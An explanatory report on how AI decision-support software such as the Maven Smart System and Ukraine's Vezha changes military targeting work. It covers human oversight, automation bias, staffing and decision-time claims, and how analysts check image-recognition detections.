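# How AI decision support changes the work of military personnel

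## Military decision support and the work it enters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to organise information and give people analyses, recommendations or draft orders. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite images, propose targets, and plan the movement of aircraft and ammunition. Staff check the software's output, and a commander decides what to do.

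Computers have helped with military decisions for decades. Older tools follow fixed rules. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and a formula returns its range. The same inputs always give the same answer. Machine-learning tools derive their own rules from examples. To recognise a missile, such a tool measures how closely an object in a new picture resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data, so its answer is probabilistic. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that machine-learning tools are harder to explain and can fail in ways that no test anticipated.

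### Six functions

Researchers have not settled on one definition of these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define them by what they do. Their July report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists six functions, and a system in their sense performs all of them:

- Ingest: the software takes in data of many kinds and keeps one store of it up to date. Drone video, position reports, weather, supply records and social media posts can all go in.
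- Generate: from that store it produces information fitted to one person's job. A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition first, with options for resupplying them.
- Enable: users build their own displays and workflows. An officer on watch can rearrange the screen around the task of that shift.
- Automate: the software does the clerical work that follows a decision. Once a person approves, the US Army's system sends the target details and the fire order to an artillery unit.
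- Share: other authorised users see the same information, minus whatever they may not see. The software can filter or redact material according to its classification and the rules for releasing it.
- Interface: the software exchanges data directly with older systems. It can read the status of guns from the program that the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery, and send orders back, so nobody retypes them.

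By this standard a program that only draws boxes around trucks is one component of a decision-support system.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the software by what it gives the user. Some tools collect and display past data, some make predictions, and some recommend actions. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, is an example of a predictive tool. It reportedly scored people in Pakistan on how closely their phone records and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. The difference matters to whoever has to check the output, because an analyst can compare a reported vehicle with a photograph but can't check a suspicion score that way. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps.

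### Advice and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system produces information that somebody has to act on before anything happens. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have had an automatic mode since the 1980s. When operators switch it on, the system engages incoming missiles and aircraft by itself.

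The separation narrows when decision-support software can also transmit orders. In the Army's artillery example above, a person must approve the recommendation before it reaches the gun crew, so the separation depends on the quality of that approval. Software far from any weapon can also affect combat. For example, a tool that schedules the transport of troops and ammunition helps determine which attacks are possible a week later.

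### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, a wider Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone video. Before the programme, people reviewed this video by eye, and by 2019 American drones had gathered more than 4 million hours of it. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir replaced it. Project Maven still includes other work, such as the recognition models that feed the Smart System.

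*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the platform from the user's side. The user sees a map that draws on feeds from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024. When recognition software finds a possible target in live video, it puts a yellow box around the object and labels it. The marked object is called a detection. The user can confirm the label, select the object as a target and ask what could strike it. The software then ranks the available aircraft or other weapons. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

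Staff used to do this by carrying information between separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke in March 2026 of "eight or nine" systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a September figure of "six, eight, ten". These are speakers' estimates, too rough to use in calculations, but the speakers agree on the kind of work that disappeared.

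Some of the tools use language models, the technology behind chatbots. One lets users ask questions about documents they upload, another supplies assistants that draw on the organisation's own data, and a third lets staff build small language-model functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, has said that the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action, or plans for which forces do what, when and in what order. Much of this account rests on Palantir's documents and demonstrations, which are decent evidence of what the tools are for but not of how well they work in a busy headquarters.

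The platform used Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on military use, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in the Guatemalan newspaper, described the move to other models. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as openly available ones, and that people building applications choose among them. Sankar also said the switch had no operational impact, though his company sells the platform.

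### Spread and status

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tried the platform in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting, and its later exercises led to a famous comparison between a cell of 20 people and one of 2,000. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function. Every combatant command held licences by early 2026.

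The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly from the 20,000 an official reported in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for September. Mazol attributed much of the demand to the war with Iran. The September figure replaces CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000, which was extrapolated from Palantir's claim that use doubles every six months. Mazol did not define a user, though, so the count could combine very different kinds of use, from looking at a map once a month to nominating targets all day.

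Maven accounts are about to become even more common. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps had told units at every level to give authorised personnel accounts from 1 October. The Pentagon had already raised the Maven contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and a March 2026 memo ordered the platform's conversion into a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget.

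It is less clear who runs the Maven Smart System programme. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November to confirm who directs it. The responsible office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after a presidential order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", but the new name did not mark a technical advance.

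### Ukraine, Israel and China

Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map where units report and track enemy positions using drones, satellites and observers on the ground. Israel's Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Journalists have described Lavender, also Israeli, as software that rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group; the Israeli military has called it a database for cross-checking intelligence. China has experimented with decision support for battlefield and strategic choices. The systems differ a good deal, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that at their core they all gather and sift intelligence from many sources, usually to help somebody choose targets.

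### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Targeting starts with a commander's guidance on what attacks should achieve. For planned air strikes the US military follows a 72-hour cycle from that guidance to the start of the day's missions, and each round covers hundreds of targets. Staffs handle unexpected targets through a faster process, but it can absorb only a few, because commanders hold back only a small number of aircraft for it. By hand, the work ran roughly like this:

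1. Finding. Imagery analysts watched drone video and studied satellite pictures, counted vehicles and people, and noted anything of interest. Other intelligence staff worked through intercepted communications and reports.
2. Developing and nominating. Targeting officers assembled a file on each target and argued for its place on a ranked list. They kept the lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different headquarters drifted apart. The air cycle allows 24 hours for this.
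3. Validating. Analysts and targeting officers checked that the target was what the file claimed and that the information was current. They compared it with the no-strike list, the record of protected places such as schools and hospitals. A legal adviser gave an opinion on whether the law permitted the attack, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
4. Approving. A commander with the authority to do so decided to attack. Approval is distinct from validation, since a commander may turn down a perfectly valid target, for instance to save scarce weapons.
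5. Choosing weapons. Planners worked out what would produce the desired effect. Closing a building for a while and destroying its contents call for different weapons. They then looked for aircraft that could deliver those weapons through the enemy's air defences.
6. Allocating forces. Planners matched aircraft with crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, and began again when the pieces did not fit. Logisticians established what fuel and ammunition units actually had.
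7. Writing orders. Staff turned the plan into a long document in a rigid format, with callsigns, radio frequencies and refuelling details for every mission. The air cycle allows six hours.
8. Striking. Aircrews or gun crews carried out the attack while the headquarters followed events.
9. Assessing. Analysts compared new imagery with the crews' reports to judge the damage, and their findings shaped the next list.

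The order varies. In an urgent strike, the commander may approve only after planners have picked the weapon.

Most targeting work happens well before a commander sees anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of it. Much of their effort used to go into collecting data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled spending 97 percent of the time on collection and 3 percent on analysis. This is his recollection, not a time study, but it explains why the software's buyers hoped to save time on collection.

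The software enters six jobs:

| Job | What the software supplies | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | Marked and labelled objects | Whether each label is right, and what the software missed |
| Targeting officer | Combined target files, target recommendations | Whether the evidence justifies a nomination |
| Legal adviser | Estimates of weapon effects and civilian harm | Whether the attack would be lawful |
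| Planner | Draft courses of action, lists of available forces | Whether a plan would work and which is best |
| Logistician | Forecast shortages, draft supply orders | Whether the stock figures are true and who gets supplies first |
| Commander | A shared picture of the battle, ranked options | Whether to act |

A target recommendation, in the second row, is a software proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. For the task in the legal adviser's row, the ICRC accepts that people may consult a computer's estimate of civilian harm, but the law requires humans to decide whether that harm is excessive, and they and their superiors answer for the decision.

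Military personnel routinely use the software for detection and targeting, but it is less established in other work. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco described systems for ammunition supply and air planning that did not yet exist. They found that the main obstacle was data locked in individual units' spreadsheets and slides, and they note that the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported in September that the Maven Smart System supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Later that month, Stanley listed integrating supply-chain work among the things "we're not good at". Both can be true if the platform has logistics users but lacks much of the data they need.

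### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Officials usually describe human control as a person being either "in the loop", where the machine has to wait for that person before it proceeds, or "on the loop", where the machine proceeds by itself while the person watches and can step in. Both phrases describe the person's position in the process, but not the work that person does.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That would be true whether an officer opens the original video, checks its date and looks for a second source, or just clicks "accept" every few seconds. The phrase "in the loop" also covers both an analyst who validates a label and a general who approves an attack, although these are different tasks.

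Human oversight is harder to assess when systems are linked. One program may detect an object, a second may recommend it as a target, and a third may rank weapons to use against it before a commander approves one. The ICRC warns that when software merges steps that people used to take separately, the last person may be left with a single yes-or-no decision, which amounts to deciding whether to trust the system. It calls this the "rubber stamp" trap. Oversight in a particular headquarters therefore depends on what the person sees, how much time they have, whether they can consult a source outside the software, and whether they are free to disregard its answer.

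### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The ICRC notes that over-reliance is a particular danger when the output fits what the user already expected. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a targeting officer nominates a bus as a target because the software labeled it a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert. For example, an analyst reviewing video may overlook a launcher in plain view because the software drew no yellow box around it.

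Algorithm aversion is the reverse: a person rejects a machine's advice even though the advice is reliable enough to follow. An analyst who once saw the software mistake a cow for a car may ignore its labels for months, even if they are right more often than the analyst's own. The same person can rely too much on the map and dismiss everything the language model writes.

How often people agree with the software is a poor measure of errors of commission, in which they accept a wrong label, and of errors of omission, in which they miss an object the software did not mark. Suppose the software marks 100 objects and labels 90 of them correctly. An analyst who accepts every label makes ten errors of commission. A colleague who rejects 30 labels, including all ten wrong ones, makes no errors of commission but also rejects 20 correct labels. Which analyst did better depends on how the harm of a wrongful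 strike compares with that of a missed target. Neither analyst's count includes objects the software never marked. The system records its labels, so a reviewer can recheck a bad one, but an error of omission usually stays hidden until the missed object is found some other way.

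## What happens to staffing and time in a targeting cell

The best-known claim about staffing comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The Iraq cell handled time-critical targets, which may move away before a routine strike can reach them. Probasco writes that many consider it the most efficient cell in American military history. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now use "20 do the work of 2,000" as the benchmark for other software they would like the military to build.

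### Twenty people and two thousand

The corps developed its version of the software through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. Soldiers practised the whole sequence from finding possible targets to firing at them, including filtering out those they could not lawfully attack. They started with simple simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside them, noted which features helped or got in the way, and changed the software on a 90-day cycle. The corps had held at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon by August 2024, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

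Probasco worked with researchers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, under an agreement with the corps. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, attended one development exercise, and received data from the corps's system. This access was unusually good, but the corps was both a partner in the research and the source of the data, and it had every reason to want a good result. The study was meant to explain how the Army managed to build the software, and only a few sentences cover the staffing comparison.

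The team's measure is vague. Probasco writes that the corps matched the Iraq cell's "performance", and CSET's summary of the study narrows this to "artillery firing efficiency". Neither description includes a unit. The two cells may have handled the same number of targets per day or taken equally long from detection to shot. The published figures also don't show how often either cell picked the wrong target. Probasco had a fair reason to leave out operational details, since the military still uses the system, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation without them.

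Sources also disagree about the date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the performance in 2022, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The earlier date is more reliable, because Probasco wrote the original study and co-wrote the paper that gives 2022. The CSIS dates match the months when the study team was doing its interviews. The date matters because it helps show which technology produced the result. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language models to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company on those networks. The corps therefore got its result from image recognition, shared data and better workflow software, without today's chatbots.

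Exercises are a poor guide to how a targeting cell would work in a war. The organisers choose the area, the hour and the number of targets, and nobody shoots back. In the first Scarlet Dragon, the target was an inflatable tank standing in the open. A wartime cell also works day and night for weeks. If the 20 people were a single eight-hour shift, continuous work would take 60 people.

The headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. Probasco writes that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, a phrase that could include people who supported it from elsewhere. The figure of 20 covers only the corps's cell, not staff at the 21 or more companies that helped build the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider air tasking much more complex than artillery, because aircraft need crews, escorts and tankers. If much of the 2003 staff worked on air strikes, a comparison with artillery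 overstates the reduction in staff.

Probasco also reports no trial of a 20-person cell with modern networks and satellite imagery but without Maven, so the study can't separate the software's contribution from 19 years of other improvements. The exercises are decent evidence that a small cell can run an artillery targeting process that once took far more people, but they don't establish that a headquarters at war could operate without 99 percent of its targeting staff.

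### Work that leaves the cell

Much of the saving comes from clerical work. Drew Cukor recalled that gathering information took 97 percent of the time and analysing it took 3 percent. If that is roughly right, a ten-hour shift included 18 minutes of analysis. Halving the time spent gathering would free almost five hours, and if all of that went to analysis, it could last about 17 times as long.

Cukor's split also allows a rough check on the corps's result. If software had removed all the gathering from the work of a 2,000-person staff and left the analysis unchanged, about 60 people's worth of work would remain, or three times the staff of the corps's cell. Either the analysis also shrank, the two headcounts cover different work, or the split is wrong. The last two are both quite likely.

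Somebody then had to move the results between systems. CSIS reports that analysts sometimes relied on printouts from terminals in different locations. Cameron Stanley described people "literally moving detections left and right" among eight or nine systems. For example, an analyst might find a launcher in one program, copy its coordinates into a second, and send them to somebody who typed them into a third. Each copy took time and could introduce a wrong digit.

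A copy could also go out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a place that moves from the target list to the no-strike list while another headquarters still works from the old file. One shared record makes that mistake less likely. This is the best argument that a cell can become both faster and more accurate. But a wrong entry in a shared record reaches everybody.

In the first exercise, an algorithm found the inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery, and the system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that passing the target had taken 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, and that the same step now took less than one minute. The improvement looks larger because the starting point was a first attempt with a prototype, and an experienced staff with radios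 might have been faster. Both times cover only passing the target, not deciding whether to attack it.

Video analysis is more complicated, because software can both shorten the work and add to it. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Software that marks objects can shorten that job. But armed forces never watched much of what they recorded. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Nobody was doing that work, so software that scans everything doesn't save those hours, and people then have to check what it detects.

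Some new work falls outside the cell, and a headcount of the cell leaves out most of it. Soldiers in the exercises noticed that image recognition got worse when the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off because accuracy had dropped. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to help set up a targeting cell in Europe. Manson recounts that the algorithms performed poorly with snow and tanks, so staff collected more satellite images and pressed companies to retrain the models overnight.

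The cell still decides whether an object is what it appears to be, whether attacking it is lawful and worthwhile, and which target should come first. Language models help mainly with the steps around those decisions. Manson says the models speed up the process but don't find the targets in imagery.

### Warnings for aircrew

Another tool speeds up threat warnings to aircrew. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to a Senate committee on 12 May 2026, according to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). On the first day of Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran, Iranian defences threatened Reaper drones and other aircraft. The intelligence that could warn the crews was Top Secret and had to reach them in a Secret version. Conley said that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get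 it into a cockpit or a drone's ground control station, but nine crew members using AI "bots" did it in two to three seconds.

That is 400 to 900 times faster. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a 20-minute-old warning could reach its crew after they had flown into range of the missile.

Conley said the arrangement put people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Nobody can read and correct an intelligence message in two seconds, so any careful checking has to happen before the tool runs or after the message has gone. This is easier to defend for warnings than for strikes, because a false alarm usually just sends a crew on a detour, whereas nobody can undo an attack on the wrong building. The tool could still leave out a detail that the crew needed, and the crew would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

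Conley also said the command had data indicating the tool "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. Seck quotes no number. To produce one, the command would have to estimate which crews would otherwise have flown into danger and how many of them Iran would have hit. The claim about speed is easier to believe because the command can confirm it from message logs.

### The time for each decision

Faster data handling lets people make more decisions an hour. One officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that sign-offs could rise from 30 an hour to 80. At that rate, the average time for each would fall from 120 seconds to 45.

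Army leaders have a larger ambition. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which includes dismissing targets as well as choosing them. It is a goal, and neither Probasco nor Army Times reports that a unit has reached it. The time it would leave is simple to work out:

average seconds per decision = 3,600 × number of people deciding ÷ decisions per hour

| Decisions per hour | People deciding at the same time | Average time for each decision |
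|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 120 seconds |
| 80 | 1 | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.6 seconds |

With 20 people, the goal means 50 decisions an hour each, fewer than the Bloomberg officer's 80. But all 20 would have to spend the entire hour making decisions, leaving nobody free to choose weapons, answer the gun crews or brief the commander. If a second person has to agree to each decision, the average time each person can spend on it drops from 72 seconds to 36.

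It is unclear from the sources who would decide. Probasco writes of firing units making the decisions, which could spread the work across many more than 20 people. Army Times describes soldiers and software helping one commander through all 1,000 decisions. A commander who personally considered each one would have 3.6 seconds for it, barely enough to read a label, and so would have to delegate most decisions or approve targets in groups.

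These averages also leave out the work done before the final sign-off. Forty-five seconds can be adequate for approving a strike on a weapons depot that analysts have studied for three weeks, if nothing has changed since, but may be far too little for a truck that the software detected five minutes ago.

An average also doesn't show how an officer divides the hour. If 70 of the 80 cases are easy and take 15 seconds each, the officer has more than four minutes for each of the other ten. Another officer might spend 45 seconds on every case, including the ten that needed a phone call. Both officers would have the same hourly total and the same average. To tell them apart, a supervisor would need the time spent on each case and a record of whether the officer opened the original image or consulted another source.

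### Where the saved time goes

When software saves time in a targeting cell, the commander can use that time in different ways, but each minute can be used only once. If 12 officers each take ten minutes to review a target, they review 72 an hour together. If new software cuts each review to five minutes, the commander could ask for 144 targets an hour. Alternatively, six officers could review the original 72 while the other six work elsewhere, or all 12 could stay, still review 72, and use the five minutes saved on each target to look for evidence that the target is wrong.

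The case for the software is that staff who no longer assemble spreadsheets can concentrate on matters that require judgement, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue. Their proposed ammunition-planning system would generate a plan in minutes, so planners could react faster or spend longer reviewing the plan and examining alternatives. The argument is plausible, because an analyst who has spent nine hours hunting for files is unlikely to be at their best when the analysis begins. CSIS goes further and says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no measurements of rigour or judgement to support this. Even with more time, staff may not work more carefully.

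Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs. They note that AI does not speed up every step equally. Suppose a target takes 60 minutes, with 50 spent gathering and passing data and ten on judgement. If software cuts the 50 minutes to one, judgement grows from a sixth of the total to ten minutes out of 11. The officers work as fast as before but now look like the bottleneck, and an impatient commander can save more than a minute only by cutting the time for judgement.

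Cross-checking is the easiest part of the work to drop. Officers learn to confirm information with a second source, sometimes after a painful mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that staff will do this less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Software can help staff find a second source faster, but if both sources repeat the same earlier report, their agreement proves very little.

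So far, the published successes mostly concern fewer staff and more targets. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged the developers by targeting efficiency. That was sensible for a new system that had to prove useful, but it gave nobody a reason to report longer reviews. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, while people's ability to verify the results was eroding. The claim about verification is a reporter's judgement, with no published audit of the checks to support it, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned of this outcome.

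A headquarters doesn't have to use all of its added capacity. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or an average of about 340 a day. A cell processes more targets than are struck, since it rejects some and saves others for later. Even so, if the figure of 5,000 is roughly right, processing speed didn't limit strikes on an average day, and commanders had room to insist on slower checks. More strikes also don't necessarily mean more success. Jon Bateman, who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded Manson that the Pentagon had put too much faith in numbers such as body counts in earlier wars.

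Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that smaller teams and shorter decision times could leave a force less resilient when the software fails. If a network goes down, 20 people can't do the manual work of 2,000, even if they all remember how. They would have to handle far fewer targets until the system came back. A headquarters can find out how many targets its staff could handle by switching the software off during an exercise.

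## Checking what image-recognition software detects

Imagery analysts used to watch drone video and note anything that mattered. Where software now marks objects in the video, analysts spend much of their shift checking those marks. They judge whether an object marked as a missile launcher is one, and whether the picture is good enough to tell. They also have to spot any launchers the software missed.

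Project Maven sent image-recognition algorithms to special operations forces in Somalia in 2017, but the first American analysts to try them soon stopped using them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson explains that the software marked far too much. It also examined each still frame separately, so it might recognise a truck in one frame and lose it in the next, making the marking flicker on and off.

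Someone who knew drone analysis then joined the team and helped adjust the display. During a live raid, the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, and some sceptics changed their minds. Even so, more than half the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. The person in the bushes is also a single case, and nobody can count the hidden people whom both the software and the screeners missed.

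### The check, step by step

Suppose the software draws a box at the edge of a wood and labels it "missile launcher". A careful check goes roughly like this:

1. Picture quality. The analyst looks at sharpness, lighting and anything that blocks the view. *UAV Intelligence Materials Decoder*, a job advert from the Ukrainian Ground Forces, lists this among the duties of a drone-imagery interpreter, who can request new pictures if the first ones are poor.
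2. The object itself. The analyst studies the raw image without the marking, measures the vehicle, counts its axles and looks for launch tubes. The marking can get in the way. Manson says the team in Somalia had to choose between a box and a blob, and a blob could hide a weapon on somebody's shoulder.
3. Time and place. The analyst combines the image with its time, GPS coordinates and telemetry, the drone's record of its own flight. A correct label on yesterday's picture may point to an empty clearing today.
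4. Another source. A thermal image, a radar return or an intercepted radio signal can support the label or count against it. A second frame from the same video adds much less, because it usually has the same flaws.
5. The verdict. The analyst confirms the label, corrects it to "fuel lorry", or rejects the detection because the box contains only a shadow. "Can't tell" should also be an option, since a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" forces a guess.
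6. Passing it on. From 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps sent Ukraine "points of interest" that often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The time stamp let the Ukrainians judge how old the information was.

Confirming a label settles what the object is, and somebody else still has to check whether it may be attacked.

Some of these steps became easier early on. In the 2017 trials, the Maven team connected its algorithm to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that put the coordinates of each marked object on a map, which analysts had done by hand. Deep Blue Horizon (2017), a blog that followed the trials, described the analyst's remaining task as correcting the algorithm, which helped it learn.

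A correction improves the software only if developers add it to the examples used for retraining. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. If the software labels a fuel lorry as a launcher and an analyst carelessly confirms it, the analyst sends a false report and may also cause the next version of the software to repeat the mistake.

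### Ukrainian drone video

Ukrainian units do this work on a large scale. They stream drone footage into Vezha, the video module of the Delta system, where people in different places can watch it together and discuss it over a voice link. In *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that the military used Vezha to identify more than 4,000 targets a day in footage from hundreds of drones.

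Avengers, the ministry's image-recognition software, works inside Vezha. The ministry reported in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that the software detects 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. If that figure covers the same period as the total number of targets, the software could have found at most 43 percent of them, and people found the rest. This comparison is rough because the ministry doesn't explain whether a tank filmed by three drones counts once or three times.

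The job adverts also suggest that people still look for targets themselves. *Decoder*, an advert for a Ukrainian drone battalion, describes the interpreter's job as detecting and identifying equipment, fortifications and personnel, working out their coordinates and entering them in the system. Another unit wants an interpreter who can work with Vezha and other parts of Delta. Neither the adverts nor the ministry's announcements give the share of detections that interpreters reject, which would be the most useful number for judging how well the checks work.

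Good records let a second person check a possible target. ABC News visited a Ukrainian drone regiment whose teams put each possible target on an interactive map with its coordinates and an image. One soldier boasted of finding as many as 30 targets in one mission. A colleague who doubts one of them can look at the image instead of having only a symbol on the map.

Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, accepts that the software makes mistakes, as people do. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), Tsvyok favours having AI recommend and a person decide. Tsvyok said the centre was still working out with the units how to measure AI's contribution to speed and accuracy.

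### Why a wrong label can have a high score

Image-recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. The score often means something narrower than the probability that the label is correct, so "launcher, 98 percent" does not necessarily mean there is a 98 percent chance that the object is a launcher.

In one common design, the software gives the object a raw score for every category it has learned, then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

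share for a category = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

Software whose only categories are launcher, tank and bus might give a vehicle raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. It converts these to shares that add up to 100 percent, and the launcher's share is e^6 ÷ (e^6 + e^2 + e^1), or about 98 percent. If the vehicle is actually a fuel lorry, "launcher" can still get nearly all of the total, because a long cylinder on a heavy chassis looks more like a launcher than like a tank or a bus. The score only compares the three categories with each other, so it can be high even when all three are wrong.

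Developers can test whether the software's confidence scores can be read as probabilities. They collect detections that scored around 90 percent and count how many were right. If about 90 in every 100 were right, the scores are well calibrated, at least for pictures like those in the test. In a different country, only 60 in 100 might be right while the screen still shows 90 percent. An analyst new to a theatre should therefore give the scores little weight until somebody has repeated the test with pictures from there.

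The score also determines what the analyst sees, because the software normally hides detections below some threshold. Lowering the threshold reveals more real launchers but also more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both missed launchers and false alarms unless the software perfectly separates launchers from everything else.

### Jungle, snow and inflatable tanks

Recognition software learns from the whole picture, including the background behind the object. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people looked much the same but appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

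Changes to the object itself can also cause errors. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled not only with snow but also with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A human analyst can usually work out that a tracked hull with a hole in the top used to be a tank. Software trained on intact tanks may find no match, or may label the wreck as something else. Mislabeling is the worse error if it leads someone to fire another missile at a vehicle that is already destroyed.

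Sometimes the camera limits what the software can detect. Manson says that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make an algorithm lose track of a ship. Low resolution can also hide details. If each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, a lorry ten metres long and three metres wide fills only 20 by 6 pixels. That may be enough to show that a large vehicle is present, but a launch tube half a metre wide would be only one pixel wide. Enlarging the image doesn't add detail, so the analyst needs a closer picture.

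Decoys are harder to check for because the software can work as designed and still mislead the analyst. The inflatable tank in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise was a practice target, but in a war the same detection could lead a unit to waste a missile on a decoy. Comparing the box with the original photograph may not help, since a good decoy also looks like a tank to a person. The analyst needs other evidence, such as engine heat, fresh tracks or movement between two images. Even this isn't conclusive, because an enemy can put a heater inside a decoy, and a real tank may sit still for days with its engine cold.

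### The 2024 comparison and later claims

The most familiar comparison between analysts and software comes from Bloomberg in 2024. According to the news platform Nordot's account of it, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. Nordot's account omits the number of images and how long the soldiers had to look, so the gap of about 24 points is only a rough guide to the models of that time.

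In May 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, made a much stronger claim, that the agency's models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Whitworth was speaking for the organisation that ran the models, and Nadibaidze and colleagues, who quote him, cite no test results to support the claim. His claim and the Bloomberg figures could both be true if he was describing the agency's best models on clear images and the figures describe tanks in mixed conditions.

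The newest figure comes from *Smart weapons*, in which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in Vezha's video, taking 2.2 seconds for each piece. The developers have a dataset of 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta. Euromaidan Press reports in *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* that the system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, by day and night.

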